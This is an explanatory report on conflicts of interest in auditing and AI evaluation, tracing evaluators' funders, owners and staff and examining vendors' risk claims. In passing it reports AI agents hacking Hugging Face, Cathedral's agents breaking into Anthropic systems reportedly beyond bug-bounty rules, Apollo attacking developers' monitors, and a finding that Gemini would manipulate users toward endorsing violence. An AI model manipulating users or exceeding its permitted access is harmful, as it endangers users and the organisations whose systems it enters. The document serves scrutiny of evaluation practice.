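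Competition can also help in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had a single rater. They also cite research that found positive effects of competition among stock analysts. Investors who use these analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly. The analysts' forecasts are also short-term, so mistakes soon become apparent, whereas many bonds do not mature for 10 or 20 years.

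### Emissions tests and the customer who wants to pass

Vehicle emissions tests offer clearer evidence on competition because there are so many of them. New York State licenses private garages to test cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities and found that those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

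A garage can attract customers by passing their cars, but not by charging less, because the state restricts the price of a test. Hubbard had already shown that Californian motorists tend to return to firms that pass their cars, and in New York, garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. A loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year in servicing and repair work, far more than the test brings in.

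Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that garages in competitive areas pass more cars simply because they see cleaner ones. One reason is that the cars take two kinds of test. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic measures the exhaust and can make temporary adjustments or even test a different car. Newer cars have a computer that records faults, which is harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, whereas cleaner cars should have raised pass rates on both tests. However, the researchers did not assign competitors at random, so the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat.

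Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers and a high risk of going out of business, were more likely than established ones to become more lenient when they faced competition. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, increased leniency by less than the one before. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

### Enron and the auditor's other services

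Public companies in the United States have long chosen and paid the accounting firms that audit their books. The best-known failure involved the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

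The audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron as a client, so the case doesn't show that the consulting fees bought the firm's silence, as many people concluded. Enron accounted for less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that handled the account. An evaluator with many clients may face a similar problem if the careers of the people who write a report depend on a single client.

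Studies of larger numbers of companies disagree about whether consulting fees compromise auditors. Using fees that US companies had begun to disclose in 2001, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on their auditor's other services showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for company performance differently and found little support for that conclusion. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors with higher consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

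The disagreement arises partly because researchers cannot observe audit quality directly and must rely on indirect signs. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in other ways. Consulting may even improve an audit by teaching the auditor more about the business.

While researchers still disagreed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The act also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, favored requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The act partly separates auditing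 a company from selling it other services, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

### Compliance certificates for software companies

Software companies often have to show business customers that they protect data. They commonly do so with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls, or certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. As with AI certification, the company pays for the assessment and its customers rely on it. Some companies also pay a compliance platform to help them collect the evidence the auditor needs.

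In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one such platform, the startup Delve, of fabricating evidence for both kinds of assessment and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly checking them (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Both outlets present the claims as allegations, so the case does not show how common false certificates are.

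A customer can learn little from a certificate. Similar reports could come from copying or from an innocent template, and the only way to tell is to examine the security controls again, as the engineering colleges did with pollution in Gujarat. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be held legally liable.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluation differs from these industries in several ways, some of which make the conflict of interest worse. A garage that fails a motorist's car has many other potential customers, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one client may struggle to replace it. The evaluator also loses access to that client's unreleased models, which no other client can provide.

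Because qualified evaluators are scarce, a developer that wants a difficult biological weapons test may have only two or three organisations to choose from, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. Limited competition may also reduce the pressure to please clients, if the findings from New York and from Becker and Milbourn's study of ratings apply. But the shortage makes the Gujarat reform harder to copy, because random assignment requires a pool of evaluators who can do the same job, and Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. These would probably suit AI companies better than a new evaluator every year.

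The shortage may also be temporary. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. New York's experience suggests that new evaluation firms need particular attention, since one with only one or two clients is in much the same position as a newly opened garage.

The most serious difference is probably that AI evaluation has no agreed measure of a correct result. In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same methods, and the law set a limit for each one. Two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they gave it different tools, tasks or amounts of time. An accuracy bonus would then reward agreement with the second evaluator, who may be wrong. Vague standards also leave more room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found among auditors.

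AI evaluations are in one respect easier to re-check than factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the same test months later. This would expose invented or badly recorded results even if experts disagreed about what the results meant. The developer would also have to keep the software around the model and give the second evaluator access. The repeated test may still be a poor guide to the current product, since *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

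Some AI evaluations also receive more scrutiny than the audits in Gujarat, which the Board barely looked at. Other researchers can examine a published AI evaluation and criticise its methods. Research on investor-paid ratings suggests that such scrutiny can reduce bias, but it cannot do so if the contract keeps the report confidential or requires the removal of details that a critic would need.

A developer that commissions an evaluation voluntarily may also want accurate results, because an undetected flaw could harm its customers or its reputation. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit or risk closure, and many wanted only the cheapest document that would satisfy the Board. As governments make AI audits compulsory, as Illinois will from 2028, more developers may take the same attitude. But when evaluation is voluntary, a developer can respond to an unwelcome result by not commissioning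 another evaluation.

AI evaluators also face few penalties for a bad report. Most have no licence that could be revoked, whereas an accounting firm can lose its right to audit public companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that someone remains liable. Penalties alone may change little, since Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates under the old rules. Their reports improved when the reform combined re-checks with changes to how auditors were paid and appointed.

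The penalties for the inspected company matter too. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer can release an AI model despite an honest, unfavourable report if no regulator, insurer or customer acts on that report.

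## Tracing the money, shares, jobs and access behind an evaluator

In Gujarat, the main tie between auditor and factory was obvious because the factory paid the auditor. Ties in AI evaluation are often less direct. An evaluator may refuse all payment from developers but depend on grants from a donor who owns shares in one of them. It may also employ a developer's former staff and run its tests on free computing credits. Different kinds of ties appear in different records, and some leave no public record.

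### Outside evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, covers 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The researchers linked every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 for everyone else.

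Different developers use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from a developer they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This concentration could mean that funders favour organisations they already know, or that few evaluators are good enough to fund, but it isn't evidence that funders changed any findings.

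The 68% figure counts every evaluation equally, although one long study of biological weapons may matter more than ten routine tests. The figure also reflects only what developers chose to cite and what evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote an evaluator's findings by giving it access or by featuring its results in a system card. System cards are therefore a better record of the outsiders a developer worked with than of those it turned away.

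### Income and donors

Tracing an evaluator's interests starts with its income. Evaluators funded by donations often have a funding page. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models. It does not give amounts. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office and has not accepted money from AI companies.

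Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, gives more detail in *Funders*, including dates and sums for most donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, or about 96% of the total from listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what each company paid.

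Readers can check these pages against tax returns. US charities file a public yearly return, Form 990, which gives total income, spending, assets and the pay of senior staff. METR's page on the donation site Every.org includes the tax number needed to find its returns. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers several years of its returns for download in *We are committed to transparency*. But a return for 2025 may not appear until late 2026, and the public copy usually leaves out donors' names. To identify donors, the reader then has to search the grant databases that some funders publish.

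Public records show some of the money behind Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to the unsigned newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's tax returns put its revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The 2024 return named no donors, but Open Philanthropy's database listed about $25 million in grants to Redwood over the years. US charities often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so revenue can fall without a funder withdrawing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought Redwood in after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July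 2026.

A developer's payment to an evaluator is a warning sign, but when METR tests a model without a fee, its donors pay for work that helps some of the world's richest companies. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them, and Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants for the same reason.

### What the donors own

A donor with shares in a developer may lose money if an evaluator reports that the developer's model is dangerous. Few evaluators publish anything about their donors' holdings. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, is an exception. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, and Transluce received nothing from the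 companies themselves.

Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic a month before donating and kept all her shares would not appear in the 32%. METR's rule has a similar gap, since it bars donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" without mentioning former ones. METR was less strict in an earlier fundraising appeal, *FYI*, where it was open to donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

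Money is harder to trace when it passes through an intermediary. Some donors give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The recipient's records may then show only the charity. Others pay into pooled funds, and an outsider usually cannot tell whose money a pooled grant contains. METR, for example, receives money from pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy.

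The funder's legal form also affects how much can be traced. A private foundation's tax return lists its investments and grants, but a limited liability company (LLC) files no such public return. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a new fund that might make large donations to nonprofits. The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. If the fund supports an evaluator, the evaluator's funding page may be the best place to find out.

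### Owners, investments and products

A for-profit evaluator has owners as well as customers. Private companies in Britain must list their shareholders in filings at Companies House, the official register. American start-ups publish no equivalent list, so outsiders depend on what companies and investors announce after a funding round.

Such announcements reveal an unusual tie at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) lists Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, among the investors. *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, by the lead investor, Menlo Ventures, describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received money from a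 fund that Menlo and Anthropic lead together, and a Menlo investor took a seat on Goodfire's board.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic was not among the named investors in that round, though the list ended with "and others". Anthropic may still hold its earlier shares, and funding announcements rarely give the size of each investor's stake.

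Anthropic, a minority investor in Goodfire, could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, while Goodfire has its own reason to keep OpenAI happy. Anthropic may have no influence over the work. OpenAI could have read about this before it chose Goodfire, so it presumably did not consider the investment disqualifying. Readers of Goodfire's findings would still want to know whether Anthropic can learn anything that Goodfire sees inside OpenAI.

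An evaluator can also be an investor. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers.

Product pages and price lists show what else an evaluator sells. Apollo Research is building Watcher, which monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. According to Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live*, Watcher works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and has a free version and one for large businesses. Apollo also attacks AI developers' own monitors to find their weaknesses. Its *From Research to Product* describes a pilot of this testing with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, in September 2026, after which Apollo helped OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it had found.

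Apollo might win customers for Watcher if the developers' monitors look weak, but it also needs the developers' cooperation. Attacking their monitors probably teaches Apollo how to build a better one, which would benefit Watcher's users but also give Apollo a commercial reason to protect its access.

### Promptfoo's new owner

Ownership can change quickly. Promptfoo makes open-source software that businesses use to test their AI applications, including by red teaming. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform for businesses that run AI agents. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting a range of providers and models.

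The deal had not yet closed at that point. By June, OpenAI was winding down its own evaluation product and recommending Promptfoo instead, according to *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026). This is consistent with a completed purchase but does not prove one.

If OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a bank that uses it to choose between OpenAI's model and a rival's is relying on a tool owned by one of the vendors it is comparing. The bank still runs the tests itself and can inspect the open-source code, so obvious favouritism would risk being noticed. A subtler bias could come from which attacks the software includes by default, or from slower support for competitors' new models. The bank can reduce this risk by adding its own attacks and running the same set on every model.

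### Staff and their next jobs

Staff pages, personal blogs and professional networking profiles show where people used to work. Ajeya Cotra, for example, is on METR's technical staff. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists her report on when powerful AI might arrive among Open Philanthropy's research. METR's funding page does not name Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, so a reader who checked only donors would miss this connection. Carlsmith left the same funder for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Neither move suggests wrongdoing.

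Future jobs are much harder to trace than past ones. METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, which is difficult because the companies' pay is rising. A researcher may therefore test a model while hoping to work for its developer, and nothing becomes public until she moves. The best available evidence is where an organisation's former staff went. A reader can also ask whether the organisation requires staff to report discussions about jobs at AI companies.

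Former employees may have kept shares, and public records rarely show this. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the same restrictions apply to people who have left, someone who moved from Anthropic to an evaluator in 2026 might be unable to get rid of the conflict.

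### Free access and computing credits

Evaluators may depend on developers for things other than money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR model access and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. In *FYI*, METR counted free access among its "conflicting incentives" and noted that several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but does not give their value.

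System cards and evaluators' reports often mention this kind of support. Transluce, for instance, promises to disclose computing credits in any research that uses them. But these documents rarely show how much of an evaluator's work would stop if one developer withdrew, which is the best measure of dependence. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the UK and US government institutes also rely on voluntary access to test models before release.

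### Six evaluators compared

The table applies this procedure to six organisations. The last column gives a question that their public statements leave open.

| Evaluator | Money | Investments, owners and other work | Dependence on developers | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and a small EU contract; nothing from AI companies | Bars donations from frontier company staff | Free access and tokens from several developers | Which developer's support could it not replace? |
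| Apollo Research | Sells Watcher to businesses | Watcher overlaps with monitors that Apollo tests | Works with Anthropic and OpenAI; moving to embedded evaluation | How much of its income comes from Watcher, and who owns it? |
| Goodfire | $200 million from investors in two rounds | Anthropic invested in 2025; sells an interpretability platform, Ember | Works inside OpenAI | How large is Anthropic's stake, and what can it see? |
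| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue from staff of Anthropic and OpenAI | No shares in developers; offers Docent, a tool for analysing agents | May accept computing credits | How much comes from former staff who kept shares? |
| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving; some paid work for developers | Owns AI and semiconductor stocks | Has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI | Which companies' shares does it own? |
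| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Helps to fund METR; belongs to a government that promotes the AI industry | Voluntary access | Could a developer withdraw after a bad result? |

An evaluator with many known ties may be less compromised than one with few. A gift from one Anthropic engineer matters less than access to an unreleased model, which only its developer can supply. An evaluator that discloses a lot will also look worse than one that discloses little. Transluce's 38% is striking partly because most organisations publish no comparable figure, and readers who penalise Transluce for it would give others a reason not to disclose theirs.

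An evaluator's funding page can also miss conflicts created by its products. Transluce said in an appeal for donations that developers had used its systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4. If Transluce later evaluated a model that its tools had helped to improve, it would be partly judging its own work, even though no money had changed hands.

### The dispute over philanthropic money

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that philanthropic funding gives evaluators only the appearance of independence. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. As he describes it, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities finance the evaluators, and staff move freely between all three. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board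 member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He then asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity built on oil wealth paid for the inspectors. He does not accuse anyone of falsifying a result.

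Much of the dispute concerns Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a project to help Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, across all its causes. Tuna said that over $200 million of this came from other donors, in an account published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. That suggests roughly four-fifths still came from the couple.

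The couple have also held shares in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, values the stake at $500 million, about 3% of its $17 billion estimate of Moskovitz's wealth, and reports that the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That valuation predates Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so any shares the vehicle kept are probably worth far more now. If the vehicle is a private foundation, its tax returns will eventually show what it holds.

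According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

A donor who has given shares to charity no longer profits from them, but the charity still has more to give away when the shares rise. To see how strong that incentive might be, suppose a charity holds $500 million in Anthropic shares and spends 5% of their value on grants each year, with a tenth of the grants going to one evaluator. If the evaluator's critical report lowered the share price by 2%, its own grant would fall from $2.5 million to $2.45 million. Losing the whole grant because the funder disliked the report would cost it 50 times as much. The funder's opinions are therefore likely to influence the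 evaluator more than the funder's shareholding does.

Those opinions may not favour the developers, since some funders fear an AI catastrophe. Leicht adds that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their advantage, presumably because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. The same exaggerated finding could please both a worried funder and an ambitious developer, and neither would have much reason to correct it.

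Bans on donations from developers' staff, such as METR's, address the most direct tie but leave others. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a backer of that fund and as the investor who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. A rule that excluded every donor with a stake in AI would now rule out many wealthy people, and perhaps anyone whose pension fund owns technology stocks.

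The shortage of experts explains the movement of staff better than it explains the concentration of money. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at AI companies or at organisations close to those companies, so excluding everyone with that background would leave evaluators with few people able to do the work. But an evaluator can still keep a developer's former employee from evaluating that developer's model, or seek donors outside the usual circle, as METR has done.

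Evaluators can also cite findings that embarrassed a developer. Founders Pledge credits FAR.AI with discovering that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, but refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has given FAR.AI $500,000, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a success.

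A finding against Google is weak evidence of how an evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares would treat Anthropic. Two cases involving Anthropic are more relevant. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn, has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. SaferAI still ranks Anthropic first and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's questions about the methodology of an Anthropic risk report.

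These cases show that evaluators with such ties can criticise Anthropic. They don't show how often evaluators softened their wording or left out a question, because nobody has repeated a sample of the work. Bak-Coleman's evidence is also limited, since a map of connections cannot show whether any of them changed a result.

AI money in philanthropy is about to grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and Pollard reports that nonprofits are preparing for donations from employees too. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Most of that money will go to other causes, but 1% of it would be $400 million a year, more than eight times the total Epoch AI has listed from Coefficient Giving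 since 2022. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Evaluators that turn down donations from AI wealth will have to compete for staff with those that accept them.

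## Checking a vendor's claim about how serious a risk is

Tracing a vendor's income and owners shows which conclusions would benefit it, but a claim that benefits the vendor may still be true. Claims about danger need separate checks because vendors influence which dangers people name, measure and publicise. A firm that sells guardrails routinely sees attacks on its customers' chatbots, so it describes and counts those attacks. Its marketing staff will publicise the count only if it is frightening. The public may then overestimate that danger even if every figure is correct.

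Five questions help to judge such a claim:

- What did the vendor count? A million "blocked attacks" may include false alarms, curious users and one person who tried the same trick a thousand times.
- Out of what? A thousand successful attacks in a million attempts is a very different danger from a thousand in two thousand.
- Who chose the sample? A vendor's customers were probably more worried than other businesses, or more often attacked, before they signed up.
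- Could any result have shown the claim to be false?
- Does the remedy match the vendor's product?

A match is a good reason to be strict about the other four answers. It doesn't refute the claim, since a firm that sincerely believes in a danger will often build a product to deal with it.

### Where AI security products cluster

The AI Defense Matrix Catalog, which the security specialists Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain, lists 239 products that defend AI systems. Its grid matches eight kinds of asset, such as the model itself or the credentials of AI agents, with six activities from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Most products cover several of the 48 cells.

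Almost half of the products cover the same cell, the protection of "runtime AI data". This data includes users' prompts, the documents a model retrieves and an agent's memory, so most guardrails belong in this cell. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help a business respond to an incident involving its AI, and two help it recover. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more of these and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label.

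These figures show where vendors offer products, not how well the products work, how many customers buy them or how much harm each kind of attack does. Vendors may have crowded into runtime protection because that is where most attacks happen. Zeltser's own explanation is that technology can do much of the work of protecting a system and detecting attacks, while response and recovery depend on people. A bank whose AI agent has deleted customer records needs staff who can decide what to shut down and whom to tell. Any consultants it hired to help would not appear in a catalogue of products. Governance also looks neglected partly because the catalogue leaves out general governance software.

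The catalogue suggests that nobody may be drawing attention to some risks. If more than a hundred products are sold to stop malicious prompts and nine to help with the aftermath, a bank's head of security will probably hear much more about the prompts. The least publicised risks may be those that a business can reduce by buying or using less. For example, vendors sell tools that manage an agent's permissions, but no vendor earns a subscription fee when a bank decides that the agent doesn't need access to customer files. People who are harmed by a bank's AI but aren't its customers don't buy protection either. Regulators, journalists and academics may still raise these risks, so a gap in the catalogue doesn't prove that they are being neglected.

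Buyers can protect themselves by deciding which risks matter to them before they talk to a vendor. At a 2025 software conference covered by InfoQ, Katharine Jarmul criticised fearmongering as a marketing tactic. She proposed that a company bring together its security, privacy, product, data, finance and risk staff to identify the threats relevant to it. The official frameworks she reviewed list hundreds of risks, which is too many for most organisations to act on.

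### Surveys of rare losses

Vendors often describe a danger by its total cost, such as the amount businesses lose to AI incidents each year. Nobody records all these losses, so the figure usually comes from a survey. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why survey estimates of cybercrime losses can be wildly wrong. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the total depends on a handful of unchecked answers.

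Suppose a vendor surveys 500 of a country's 100,000 businesses, so each answer represents 200 businesses. In the survey, 490 businesses report no loss and nine report losing £10,000 each. The table shows how the national estimate depends on the loss reported by the remaining business.

| The last business reports | Estimated national loss |
|---|---|
| £2 million | £418 million |
| £200,000, because the first answer had an extra zero | £58 million |
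| No loss | £18 million |

A single answer accounts for 96% of the highest estimate. The 490 businesses that lost nothing cannot report a loss below zero, so any mistake they make raises the total. In a survey of people's heights, by contrast, mistakes would largely cancel out because some people would overstate their height and others would understate it.

Even if every answer is accurate, a survey's estimate of total losses will vary widely depending on whether the sample includes a business with a huge loss. A larger sample reduces that problem but creates more chances for a wildly inaccurate answer. Businesses that have suffered an attack may also be more willing to take part. A reader should look for the number of respondents who reported any loss, the largest loss, and the total without it. A vendor's estimate deserves very little weight if only the total is published.

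### Claims that no evidence could refute

Other claims have no figures to check. A vendor might tell a bank that the bank's chatbot is not secure without a guardrail. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, showed that no observation could prove such a statement wrong. To refute it, the bank would need to show that the chatbot is secure without one. Although a single successful attack would prove that the chatbot is insecure, years without a known attack wouldn't prove that it is secure.

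A single successful attack can refute the opposite claim, that a guardrail is enough to make the chatbot secure. Herley pointed out that this asymmetry makes security measures accumulate. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no event can justify removing one. A bank that accepts every vendor's claim that its measure is indispensable also has no way to decide which to pay for first.

A claim that can't be tested may still be good advice, but the bank can ask the vendor for a version that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the vendor could claim that 4% of banks without a guardrail leaked customer records through a chatbot last year, compared with 1% of banks with one. The bank could then ask how the vendor found out, whether the two groups of banks were similar and whether the difference justifies the price. If the vendor has no such data because the threat is new, it can at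 least explain how an attack would work and what it would cost this bank.

### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and two employees of the vendor Safe Security released a working paper about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

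That figure does not support the title, because the researchers labelled whole groups as AI-enabled and then counted all their attacks, whether or not AI had played any part in them. They also gave little evidence for the labels. For Akira, a group that accounted for 314 attacks, they cited a web page whose title includes the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast about the year after the attacks.

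A bigger problem is that the total of 2,811 seems to include only attacks by groups that the researchers linked to AI. A later table in the paper covers ten "AI associated" ransomware groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of these groups account for the 2,272 attacks, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. If the total covers only these ten groups, the 80.83% is the eight groups' share of attacks by all ten, and it leaves out all other ransomware attackers that year. The paper also describes 2,811 as the total for 2023 and 2024 together, although the ten groups in the table carried out 5,562 attacks in those two years.

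The title page identifies one author as Safe Security's co-founder, but the paper has no statement about conflicts of interest or funding. It recommends using AI to quantify cyber risk, and in support cites a Safe Security blog post about how the company's product is transforming risk management. It also recommends simulations and cites earlier work by Siegel and Zeijlemaker, so the academics were promoting their own research too. Plenty of other companies offer many of the other remedies, such as automatic software updates.

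The figure spread before anyone prominent challenged it. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Later the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he said he monitored many of the groups himself and that the claims about their use of AI were untrue. He also objected that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as an example of AI.

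MIT Sloan then took the paper down and said it was updating it in response to reviews. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, it also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. These points are far more modest and are hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places.

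Safe Security's involvement may not have caused the errors, since academics also produce bad estimates without vendors. A bad estimate from 2025 also doesn't show that AI-driven attacks are rare today. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that incident responders mostly saw stolen passwords and devices without security updates. AI agents have become much better at hacking since then, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

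### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, sells AI security tools to the government and to companies. In October 2026 it reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, draws on the Washington Post, whose reporters saw a draft of Cathedral's report.

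The two companies agree that the intrusion happened. Cathedral's agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting records, salaries, job offer details and staff messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, and said that it had closed the route and informed federal officials. It also said that the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

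Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how much the intrusion matters. In its draft, Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies and warned that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and of not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

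Both companies had something to gain. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and a threat to national security would interest its government customers. Anthropic was about to go public and needed customers and investors to trust it.

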